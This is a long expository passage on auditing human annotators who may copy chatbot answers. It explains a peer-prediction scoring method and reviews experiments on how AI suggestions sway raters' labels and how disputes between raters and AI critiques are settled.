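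*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from people online, found that most of the textual signs of AI writing they use require subjective judgment, although leftover formatting codes are fairly clear. When they detected AI-written answers, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a warning label, and 25% set them aside for separate analysis. The last two options do less damage if the suspicion is wrong, and they let an auditor check whether the suspicious answers change the results.

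### When the answer is a choice

A text detector doesn't work when the rater only picks an option, because the label "flawed" looks the same whether it comes from careful reading, a guess or a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other answers with a fixed format. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions.

An auditor could run a popular model on the same items and look for raters whose labels match it, but this would also flag good raters, who tend to agree with a good model. In the running example, the unaided rater agrees with the assistant on 754 of 1,000 answers. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a statistical test, based on Krippendorff's alpha, of whether a model can blend into a group of human annotators. If a model passes this test on a task, ordinary agreement statistics won't identify a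 rater who copies it on that task.

Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this problem by looking for agreement between raters that the model's answers can't account for. It belongs to a field called *peer prediction*, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the truth. If two honest raters both notice a flaw that the model missed, their agreement about it can't have come from the model.

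### Scoring what the model cannot explain

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between two labels that a rater could report for an item. The honest label $X_i$ is rater $i$'s best judgment after careful work. The low-effort label $Z_i$ could come from a chatbot, for example. The auditor sees only the reported label $\hat X_i$ and doesn't know which of the two it is.

The auditor runs a model on the items to obtain a further label, $Z$, for each one, then sorts the items by that label. Within each group, the auditor calculates how often two raters report a given pair of labels, and subtracts how often that would happen if their labels were unrelated:

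$$\Delta_{h,l,k} = P(\hat X_i = h, \hat X_j = l \mid Z = k) - P(\hat X_i = h \mid Z = k)\,P(\hat X_j = l \mid Z = k)$$

Two labels count as agreeing if this difference is positive. With "flawed" and "sound", that normally means the labels are identical. On a five-point preference scale, "slightly better" and "clearly better" might also count as agreeing.

The auditor then scores each rater's label on an item in two steps:

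1. *Bonus*: choose another rater who labeled the same item. Add 1 if the two labels agree.
2. *Penalty*: choose a different item that the other rater labeled and that has the same $Z$. Subtract 1 if the first rater's label on the original item agrees with the other rater's label on this one.

The penalty removes agreement that comes from general habits, such as calling most answers sound, and agreement that follows from knowing $Z$. If $A_k$ is the share of bonuses in group $k$ and $C_k$ the share of penalties, the rater's score is

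$$S_i = \sum_k P(Z = k)\,(A_k - C_k)$$

In a hypothetical example limited to items that the auditor's model calls flawed, two honest raters both say "flawed" on 60% of the items, both say "sound" on 20%, and disagree on the other 20%. Each rater says "flawed" in half of the disagreements. The table shows these figures, with those for unrelated labels in parentheses.

| | Second rater says "flawed" | Second rater says "sound" |
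|---|---|---|
| First rater says "flawed" | 60% (49%) | 10% (21%) |
| First rater says "sound" | 10% (21%) | 20% (9%) |

The raters agree on 80% of items. Each labels 70% of them "flawed", so their labels from different items agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

A copier whose chatbot always gives the same answer as the auditor's model calls every one of these items flawed. The copier and an honest rater agree on 70% of items, but their labels also match 70% of the time when taken from different items, so the copier scores 0. Two copiers agree with each other every time, which would be a perfect score under ordinary agreement, but they also score 0 here because their penalties equal their bonuses.

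Raters who guess also score 0 on average. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes tried to sabotage the training by choosing the worst response. A rater who reversed every honest label in the worked case would score −0.22.

### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove two results. One shows that no cheating strategy can beat honest work by more than a small margin, but it needs two strong assumptions. A copier's chatbot must reveal almost nothing about the true answer beyond what the auditor learns from $Z$, and two copiers' chatbots must be almost independent of each other given $Z$ and the true answer.

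The other result covers only *naive* cheating, in which a rater works honestly on some items and copies or guesses on the rest without first judging those items. It uses a measure of how much two labels, $A$ and $B$, have in common after accounting for $Z$:

$$I(A;B \mid Z) = \sum_z P(z)\sum_{a,b}\bigl|P(a,b \mid z) - P(a \mid z)P(b \mid z)\bigr|$$

In the worked case, each of the four cells in the table differs from chance by 0.11, so the measure is 0.44. The rater's score counts only the two positive differences and is therefore half as large. Honest work earns the highest expected score if

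$$I(X_i;X_j \mid Z) > \max\bigl(I(Z_i;Z_j \mid Z),\ I(Z_i;X_j \mid Z)\bigr)$$

Two honest raters must have more in common than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest rater do.

Zhang and colleagues checked these assumptions with five language models, and the strong assumptions generally failed. Even two runs of the same model had something in common that a third run didn't explain. The weaker assumption held in almost every case where the auditor used the same model as the copier. The exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where the measure was 0.256 for two GPT-4 copiers and 0.225 for two honest raters.

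### Tests on simulated copiers

Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the raters in two existing ones with simulated cheaters. One dataset contains 3,459 social media comments that workers had labeled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and the other contains 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. The simulated cheaters copied a language model, guessed at random or usually gave the most common label. Each kind made up as much as 20% of the raters.

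They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random guessing would get 0.5. On the preference data, with cheaters who used GPT-4, the method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the Dawid and Skene model, 0.70 for two other baselines, and 0.65 for simple agreement. The method was also more consistent across trials. In the worst tenth, its AUC was at most 0.77, while the baselines fell to 0.45 or lower, which means they ranked cheaters above original raters more often than not.

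This success came in the one setting where the weaker assumption had failed. That is probably because most raters were still honest, so a copier's randomly chosen partner usually was too. If copiers became the majority, they could raise one another's scores.

The advantage was much smaller on the other dataset. With GPT-4 copiers, the method scored 0.85 to 0.94 on the three labels there, only 0.01 to 0.02 above the best baseline. The Dawid and Skene model did better on the preference data when the copiers used GPT-3.5, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.91.

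An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing people on their score alone. Some of the original raters scored below the average cheater. A few may have been real cheaters, as Zhang and colleagues point out, or may have had unusually difficult items. Chance also affects the scores, because workers in the social media dataset labeled only 73 comments each on average.

In the running example, if two unaided raters make their mistakes independently and the auditor's model gives the same verdicts as the assistant, their expected score is 0.066, compared with 0 for the copier. The score is lower than in the worked case because the assistant's verdict already explains most of the raters' agreement. Chance can hide such a small difference, so with one bonus and one penalty per item, an auditor would need about 860 items per rater to tell an unaided rater from a copier with a 5% chance of mistaking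 either for the other. None of these items needs a reference label, but a rater could copy for weeks before the auditor could detect it from the score.

### Raters the method misses

The auditor needs to use the same model as the copier. Suppose that in the worked case the copier's chatbot labels "flawed" only 90% of the items that the auditor's model labels "flawed". Suppose also that honest raters label "flawed" 74% of the items on which the two models agree and 34% of the other tenth. The copier then scores 0.07 instead of 0, because the chatbot's labels provide some information that the auditor's model does not.

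An auditor who doesn't know which chatbot raters use can calculate the score with several models and keep the lowest result. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with copiers who randomly used one of two models, both available to the auditor, and this approach remained the steadiest method. If every copier uses a different model, the problem is smaller, because their labels have less in common and the Dawid and Skene model can identify them as outliers. In most of the tests, running a model on only half the items was enough to beat the same score without $Z$.

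Occasional copying is hard to detect. A rater who copies a random half of the items in the worked case still scores 0.11, and one who copies a tenth scores about 0.20. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 40% of assisted submissions involved only one exchange with the chatbot, so this kind of use may be common.

Raters who combine their own judgment with the chatbot's can escape detection almost completely. Suppose a rater in the worked case judges every item but adopts the chatbot's verdict when unsure. Out of every 100 of these items, the rater would have called 30 "sound" but switches 12 of them to "flawed". An honest colleague calls 8 of those 12 flawed. The rater's agreement with the colleague rises to 84% and chance agreement to about 63%, so the score is 0.21, almost the same as for fully independent work.

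Raters can even raise their scores by combining their own judgment with a chatbot's. In an artificial example by Zhang and colleagues, two raters report one of the labels only when their own judgment and their chatbot's both point to it. With one choice of numbers, this raises their score from 0.28 to 0.32. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies impractical for people trying to save effort, but someone who reads the item and then asks a chatbot about the difficult cases isn't necessarily one of them.

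The method also assumes that honest people have knowledge the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement if models became much better than people at the task. Two raters who shared a misconception would then earn points for it, while a rater who knew better would look like a copier. The most capable model in their tests was GPT-4, from 2023, so an auditor would need to recheck the assumptions with current models.

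The researchers also tried a rougher version of the method for written answers, using reviews of 500 conference papers. GPT-4 converted each review into 19 scores on qualities such as novelty and clarity, and the researchers removed whatever each review had in common with an AI-written one before comparing reviewers. This identified simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly. An annotation operation could try the same approach on the critiques its raters write.

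### When the assistant is permitted

If the operation supplies the assistant, the auditor knows exactly what it suggested, but a rater who agrees with it may be right to do so. In the running example, a perfect rater would accept 88% of the assistant's verdicts, the checking rater accepts 91.8%, and the copier accepts all of them. A rule that flagged acceptance above 90% would catch both the copier and the checking rater. If the assistant were right 98% of the time, even the perfect rater would accept 98% of its verdicts.

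Acceptance rates are more informative when the auditor calculates them separately for items where the assistant is right and items where it is wrong. The first rate minus the second is $1 - o - u$, where $o$ and $u$ are the overcorrection and undercorrection rates from the first section.

| Rater | Agrees when the assistant is right | Agrees when the assistant is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
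| Copier | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Unaided rater | 83.2% | 18.3% | 64.8 points |
| Checking rater | 97.5% | 50% | 47.5 points |
| Perfect rater | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

A difference near zero means the rater's decisions don't depend on whether the assistant is right. A rater who copies the assistant would produce this result, but so would one who tries hard but can't judge the items. The auditor needs reference labels for this comparison and enough assistant errors to estimate the second rate.

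Zhang and colleagues' score is a poor substitute here because it gives raters no credit for accepting a correct suggestion, which improves the label but adds nothing the assistant didn't already provide. In the running example, the checking rater would score 0.052 when compared with an unaided colleague, and another unaided rater would score 0.066, although the checking rater is right 91.8% of the time and the unaided rater 83%. Zhang and colleagues leave separating cheating from productive use of AI to future work.

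An auditor can learn more from a rater's first answer if it is recorded before the suggestion appears. When that answer differs from the suggestion, the auditor can check whether the rater switches more often when the assistant is right.

Suppose the unaided rater gives first answers to all 1,000 items and then sees the assistant's verdicts. Both are right on 732 items. They disagree on 246, of which the assistant is right on 148 and the rater on 98. If the rater switches on 120 of the 148 and on 30 of the 98, the final accuracy is (732 + 120 + 68) / 1,000 = 92%. The rater switches 81% of the time when the assistant is right and 31% when it is wrong, which is good evidence that the rater is weighing the suggestions.

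If the rater instead changes their answer on all 246, the final labels are identical to the copier's. The final labels alone would suggest that this person never read the items, but the first answers show that they did. This rater can judge the items but defers too readily, and needs different training or a different interface rather than an accusation of cheating.

Raters may put little effort into first answers if only the final answer counts. An operation can instead compare them with an unaided group. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* made this comparison with 200 quotations from each of two collections and five annotators per quotation. The unaided group shows how often people would have chosen the suggested label anyway. In the running example, that happens on 75.4% of items, so the checking rater's acceptance rate of 91.8% is 16.4 points higher than it would be without the assistant's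 influence. This gives the auditor a better baseline than zero, but it can't identify which of the rater's decisions the assistant changed.

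## Experiments on how suggestions change labels, 2025 and 2026

An unaided group gives an auditor a fair baseline only if it resembles the assisted group. If an operation gives the assistant to its newest raters first, or turns it off for easy items, any difference in the labels could come from the raters or the items rather than the assistant. The auditor can avoid this problem by randomizing whether a rater sees a suggestion, or whether the suggestion is right.

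### Hiding the suggestion or changing it

In a *withholding experiment*, chance decides who sees the suggestion. Suppose the unaided rater in the running example would work like the checking rater if the assistant's verdicts were visible. The experiment would then find these numbers of correct labels:

| | Assistant right (880 items) | Assistant wrong (120 items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion hidden | 732 | 98 | 830 |
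| Suggestion shown | 858 | 60 | 918 |
| Change | +126 | −38 | +88 |

Overall accuracy rises by 8.8 points, but the rater now gets 38 fewer of the assistant-error items right. If $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the unaided rater's accuracy where the assistant is right and where it is wrong, the change in accuracy is

$$a\,[(1-o)-h_1] + (1-a)\,[(1-u)-h_0]$$

In a *wrong-suggestion experiment*, every rater sees a suggestion that is randomly chosen to be right or wrong. Accuracy with right suggestions minus accuracy with wrong ones is $(1-o)-(1-u) = u-o$. This difference is 100 percentage points for the copier, 47.5 for the checking rater, and 0 for a rater who ignores the suggestions.

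Comparing the items an assistant gets right with those it gets wrong doesn't give this result, because an assistant tends to fail on items that people also find hard. In a wrong-suggestion experiment, both groups judge the same items, as with the paired critiques of planted flaws.

An experiment that deliberately shows annotators wrong suggestions can't show whether the assistant improves the labels overall, because every annotator works with the assistant. An experiment that withholds some suggestions can, but it provides little evidence about assistant errors if they are rare. An auditor who needs to measure both can randomly show annotators a right suggestion, a wrong one or none.

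### Running the experiments in live work

An operation can run a continuous withholding experiment by having its labeling software hide the assistant's suggestion on a random 5% of each rater's items. If 20 raters each label 1,000 items a week, it gets 1,000 unaided labels a week. It can then compare how often raters choose the assistant's label when they see it and when they don't, without needing reference labels.

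In the running example, a week's data would estimate the unaided rate for the whole workforce to within about 2.7 points, or somewhat more if raters differ a lot. For a single rater, with only 50 unaided labels, the margin is about 12 points, so conclusions about individuals take months. The operation can keep the unaided labels. If the assistant improves accuracy by 8.8 points, hiding it on 50 items loses about four correct labels per rater per week.

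A rater who sees suggestions on 95% of items may judge the other 5% differently from a rater who never sees them. The first rater may be out of practice, or may have learned the guidelines from the assistant. An operation can test for this by having some raters work without the assistant for several weeks, but this requires many raters.

A wrong-suggestion experiment needs items with reliable reference labels. The operation could add 20 such items to each rater's weekly work and show wrong suggestions on a random half of them, preferably suggestions that resemble the assistant's real errors. This would raise the share of wrong suggestions from 12% to just under 13%. If the assistant were wrong only 2% of the time, the share would rise to almost 3%, and raters might trust the assistant less. The operation has to exclude the experiment's labels from its dataset.

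### Crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara compared crowdworkers who saw suggestions with others who didn't. The main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Getting back to normal". The full experiment had 410 annotators from Prolific, each working in only one condition. Five people labeled each quotation.

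A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4. One saw them as a list of "suggested tags", one saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, and one saw them as highlighted options in the labeling form. The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also chosen.

| Annotators who chose the suggested label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
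|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting produced the most unanimous labels. With suggestions from Llama, Meta's open model, the overlap at the majority threshold was lower, at 65%.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Without them, a majority of annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotations. When GPT-4's tags were listed under the text, a majority applied it to 19, which would make it look like one of the more common motives for getting vaccinated.

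### Why the check questions missed the change

Schroeder and colleagues mixed two check questions into each annotator's work. Annotators failed 11.6% of them overall, with no statistically significant difference between conditions. An operation that monitored only these failures would have concluded that the suggestions had no effect. If it had tracked agreement as well, the rise in consensus would have looked like an improvement.

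The researchers had chosen check questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 annotators agreed in a pilot without suggestions. Such questions can identify annotators who don't read or understand the task, but they can't show much influence from suggestions, because nearly everyone already gives the same answer. To detect that influence, an audit needs items on which a suggestion could plausibly change someone's mind, including some on which the suggestion is wrong.

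The changed labels aren't necessarily worse. Agreement among unaided annotators was low to medium, and no expert had established which labels were right. With 20 labels to consider, people can overlook one that applies, and a suggestion can remind them of it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, for example, annotators missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian, but a language model flagged it.

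But a suggestion can also replace one reasonable interpretation with another. GPT-4 may have used a broader definition of "Health Education & Support" than the annotators did. If the goal is to learn how people understand the conversations, labels that follow GPT-4's interpretation are less useful, even if each one is defensible. To find out whether the suggestions improved the labels, someone would have to judge the disputed quotations without knowing which labels came from assisted annotators.

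### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

The F1 score is a common measure of how well a model's labels match reference labels. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's labels that are in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues used the unaided majority labels as the reference. The score rose to 0.79 when they used labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, although GPT-4's labels hadn't changed. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions.

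This can distort comparisons between models. In the running example, the checking rater accepts 918 of the assistant's 1,000 verdicts, so the assistant would score 91.8% against the rater's labels, although its true accuracy is 88%. An equally accurate model that makes unrelated errors would score only about 82%. Against the unaided rater's labels, both models would score about 75%. Those scores are too low because the rater also makes mistakes, but they correctly show that the models are equally accurate.

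The same problem arises when an expert sets the reference labels after reading the AI's output. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge that scores teaching videos from one to five. A researcher set the reference scores after reviewing blind scores from 12 raters, the raters' discussion and the AI's comments. The judge's average error was 0.55 points against this reference, but 0.85 against a consensus of the blind scores alone.

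Some of that difference may come from a more accurate reference. In one video, the narrator places DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 human raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. An auditor can't tell from the two error figures how much of the difference comes from corrections like this and how much from the AI's influence on the researcher.

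Some projects report people's agreement with a model as evidence that the model is reliable. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. The researchers tried having them label without seeing the model's output, then returned to having them correct it. Agreement measured through correction is likely to overstate how often people would have chosen the same labels without seeing the model's.

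### Deliberately wrong values in emissions tables

Beck and colleagues chose a task with objective answers. Their 2,784 participants, also from Prolific, saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement of the company's greenhouse gas emissions for a certain year and category, "according to the AI". The participants had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and modeled the errors on ones language models had made on similar tables.

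The first three suggestions were all correct for a random half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. The remaining seven suggestions were the same for everyone, with four wrong and three correct, and the researchers scored only these seven.

Participants caught 82% of misspelled values, such as ones with two digits confused, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the annotation rules to detect. On another table, the suggestion was right but recognizing this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

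An audit that planted only typing errors would therefore have greatly overrated these participants. But each figure comes from very few tables. The experiment also had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many people would have applied the rules correctly on their own.

Starting with three right or three wrong suggestions made no meaningful difference to performance on the later tables. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants also made no meaningful difference.

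### Extra work and attitudes to AI

In a second random split, half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections than those who only had to mark it as incorrect, with more undercorrection and less overcorrection.

The paper's abstract stresses that this requirement made people accept more wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Yet accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%). In a regression that also accounted for participants' characteristics and time spent, accuracy didn't differ. The extra work led to more errors of this kind and fewer of the other, but there is only weak evidence that it reduced the total.

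That shift can help or hurt an operation, depending on how often its assistant is wrong. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so undercorrection counted slightly more than overcorrection. In the running example, where overcorrection does far more harm, requiring annotators to supply a correct value might improve overall accuracy while leaving more of the assistant's errors in the data. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create extra work for the person who rejects it.

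A week earlier, some participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favorable attitudes missed more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. This association remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But other differences between participants could explain it, because the researchers didn't assign attitudes at random.

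The experiment also favored skeptics because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected every suggestion without reading the tables would have been right more often than someone who accepted every one. With an assistant that is right 88% of the time, skeptics might still catch more of its errors but lose accuracy by rejecting too many correct suggestions. An operation that chose skeptical raters because of this experiment could make its labels worse.

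### What response time reveals

Time spent is easy to record, but it was almost unrelated to accuracy in this experiment (the correlation was below 0.04). Participants averaged 55 seconds both on suggestions they judged correctly and on those they judged incorrectly. They also spent about the same time on right and wrong suggestions, so a longer pause did not mean that someone had noticed an error.

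The regression did find an association. When Beck and colleagues divided participants into quarters by time spent, the slower ones were more accurate and missed fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more correct ones. The simple correlation may have missed this pattern because a few people left the screen open for a long time, or because it didn't account for other differences between participants, such as age, as the regression did. Either way, time spent is not a reliable way to judge an individual rater.

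Suggestions don't always speed people up. In the New York experiment, unaided annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quotation, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. The assisted annotators also answered an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, which may account for the difference. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* that trained annotators worked 25% faster with suggestions.

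Tools that speed up work can also either preserve accuracy or reduce it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. A tool that retrieved relevant passages made them faster than reading the whole document, with comparable quality. Explanations from a language model also made them fast, but they trusted the AI too much and became less accurate. An auditor who saw only the response times couldn't have told the two groups apart.

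Very short times are more informative than long ones. The quotations that Schroeder and colleagues used averaged 592 characters, which takes most people around 25 seconds to read. A rater who submits a label after three seconds hasn't read the whole quotation. Taking a minute doesn't show that a rater read it, because someone copying the suggested label can wait before submitting.

### Trained annotators and factual records

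Gu and colleagues studied annotators who work on the Global Terrorism Database. All have at least a master's degree and receive about eight hours of presentations, followed by supervised practice. For 212 sets of news documents, they recorded nine facts about each event, such as the country, the weapon type and the number of people killed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the suggestions.

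Annotators used these suggestions about 60% of the time, ranging from 92% for the country to 40% for the exact location. Gu and colleagues report that annotators who hadn't seen the suggestions agreed with them about 55% of the time. This would mean the suggestions changed few answers, in contrast to the rise from 40% to over 80% among crowdworkers. However, the paper's appendix describes the comparison as one between assisted and unassisted annotators, so the 60% and 55% figures may not measure the same thing.

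The low adoption rate for locations suggests that the annotators didn't accept every suggestion. The rate was low partly because the model often suggested a whole region when the database needed a village. Gu and colleagues also interpret higher agreement among assisted annotators as evidence that the suggestions helped, but these annotators had all seen the same suggestions. The models they tested often invented a value when the documents contained none, and agreement doesn't show how many of these invented values the annotators kept.

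The teaching-video study tested whether 12 experienced raters would catch errors that the researchers had planted in an AI's scores. The raters first scored the videos blind. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. They knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points. They disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were approximately right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

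The raters' own scores became more accurate on the items without planted errors. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The improvement in accuracy was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when the reference scores were based only on the blind ratings. No group scored the videos a second time without AI, so practice could also explain some of the improvement. Dong and colleagues treat the higher alpha as independent evidence of more consistent judgment, but the raters could also have agreed more because they saw the same AI scores.

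### Newer models and harder tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The AI assistants were recent versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer among three raters.

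| | Sonnet, no assistance | Sonnet, assisted | Gemini, no assistance | Gemini, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because assisted raters did better where the model was right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. An audit of overall accuracy would therefore have missed that raters made far fewer corrections.

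Assisted raters were wrong on 79% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but unaided raters were also wrong on 63%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that assistance caused the drop in accuracy. They classified the models' answers as right or wrong from separate runs, so a rater may have seen a different answer from the one classified.

Offering raters alternative answers didn't reliably correct Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another option on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test about AI lies and 16% on a test about emotional conversations. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't following its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or the right answers may have been hard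 for people to recognize.

### Why the results conflict

Crowdworkers followed GPT-4's interpretations of conversations much more often than trained annotators seem to have followed GPT-4o-mini's facts about terrorist attacks. The tasks and models differed as well as the training, so the training may not explain the gap. Comparisons within a study are more informative. The same participants caught most misspelled values in the emissions tables but few violations of the rules, so the knowledge needed to spot an error matters. The model also matters, since the New York annotators adopted fewer of Llama's suggestions than GPT-4's.

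Results also conflict on whether explanations help. Jain and colleagues found that fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided fact-checkers when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments seemed to reduce the problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the opposite for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, the best result on both measures. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answer.

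One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains the information needed to check an argument about it. A fact-checker has to look for that information elsewhere, and may rely on an explanation instead.

Whether such results look good also depends on the model's accuracy. The model in the LSAT study was right only 60% of the time, so the participants easily beat it. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 88% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.88 × 0.892 + 0.12 × 0.475 = 84%, which is lower than the 88% they would get by copying its answers.

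Some projects ask for the rater's own judgment before showing the AI's. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI analysis and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. With the most harmful model, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6.6% of cases.

Annotators for *SciPaths* (2026), a dataset about how scientific discoveries build on earlier work, drafted their own answers before consulting a language model. In a small pilot, pairs of assisted and unassisted annotators agreed at similar rates, between 69.3% and 78.1% on the main task. Drafting first may have protected their independence, but the assisted annotators also used different models, so they had no single set of suggestions to copy. The pilot can't show which of these kept agreement from rising.

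## Settling disagreements between a rater and a critique

Raters who write down their own answer before consulting an assistant, as the SciPaths annotators did, will sometimes find that the assistant's answer differs. Disagreements also arise when a rater reads a critique first and rejects it. In both cases, the operation needs a rule for which label goes into the dataset.

### Four ways to settle a dispute

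The rule that takes the least staff time is to let the rater decide and give a reason. The rater sees the answer and the critique, and nobody else looks at the item unless an auditor samples it later. If raters have to give a reason only when they reject a critique, accepting it becomes the easier choice, as in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, so it seems safer to ask for a reason for every decision.

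A second rater can also break the tie, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with both views. In the running example, the checking rater disputes 82 of the assistant's verdicts and is right about 60 of them. If the unaided rater broke these ties without seeing either view, about 67 of the 82 labels would be right, and overall accuracy would rise from 91.8% to 92.5%. This optimistically assumes that disputed answers are no harder than others. A tie-breaker who was right in less than 73% of these disputes would make the labels less accurate than keeping the checking rater's decisions.

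Many disputes go to a senior reviewer or a panel, who usually see both positions and any reasons given for them. In *WhoSaidIt*, a labeling project by the language-learning company Duolingo, raters judged each text before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between rater and model, and kept the rater's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

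Adjudicators don't always have to be experts. Beck's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes a dataset of emissions figures from company reports for which non-experts adjudicated a language model's labels, substantially reducing the need for specialists. But participants in the later emissions experiment were much better at catching misspelled values than violations of the annotation rules. Non-experts could therefore settle disputes that only require checking the page and pass those that depend on the rules to specialists.

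Finally, an operation can require every alleged flaw to come with evidence that someone else can check, such as an input that crashes the program or a passage that contradicts the answer. The person who decides sees the allegation and the evidence, and doesn't need to know who supplied them. In the running example, the alleged flaw comes from the assistant in 44 of the 82 disputes and from the rater in the other 38, so the requirement has to apply to both. This requirement works well for invented bugs, but not for complaints about tone.

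### Adjudicators who know which view came from the AI

An adjudicator who knows that one view came from an AI system might defer to it or dismiss it too readily. Knowing the source could also help, because AI systems make characteristic mistakes.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. They saw boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The study randomly assigned whether the first reader was an AI system or another radiologist and, separately, whether the second reader was told which. All four radiologists had received a summary of the AI system's accuracy and common errors.

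Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first reading and 13.6% when they didn't. According to the paper's abstract, the increase came from learning that the first reader was AI, but the results section appears to combine AI and human first readers. If so, the experiment supports telling adjudicators the source but doesn't show how they react to AI specifically.

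In a separate analysis that accounted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was AI. Most of this difference came from second readers removing the AI system's false alarms. The second readers may have been more skeptical of AI, or its false alarms may have been easier to recognize.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI system had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had marked. They knew the mark came from AI in only seven of the 13 cases, so distrust of AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the boxes may have been imprecise, or that false alarms elsewhere may have distracted the readers.

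The study had four second readers, too few to settle the question for annotation work. Its AI system also raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and skepticism would be less useful with a more accurate system. An operation could run its own test by hiding from adjudicators, in a random half of disputes, which view is the rater's and which is the AI's, then comparing the decisions with reference labels. It would have to put both views into the same format, because adjudicators may recognize a chatbot's style.

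### Who tends to be right

How often the rater wins a dispute depends heavily on whether they saw the assistant's verdict before deciding. The checking rater, who sees it first, wins 73% of disputes. The unaided rater, who judges every answer before seeing the verdicts, wins only 98 of 246 (40%). Siding with the rater when in doubt would therefore suit disputes with the checking rater but lead to worse decisions in disputes with the unaided rater.

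The second readers in the mammogram study resembled the checking rater. They disagreed with the first reader in 281 of 1,760 readings and were right in 213 of these (76%), mostly because they removed false alarms.

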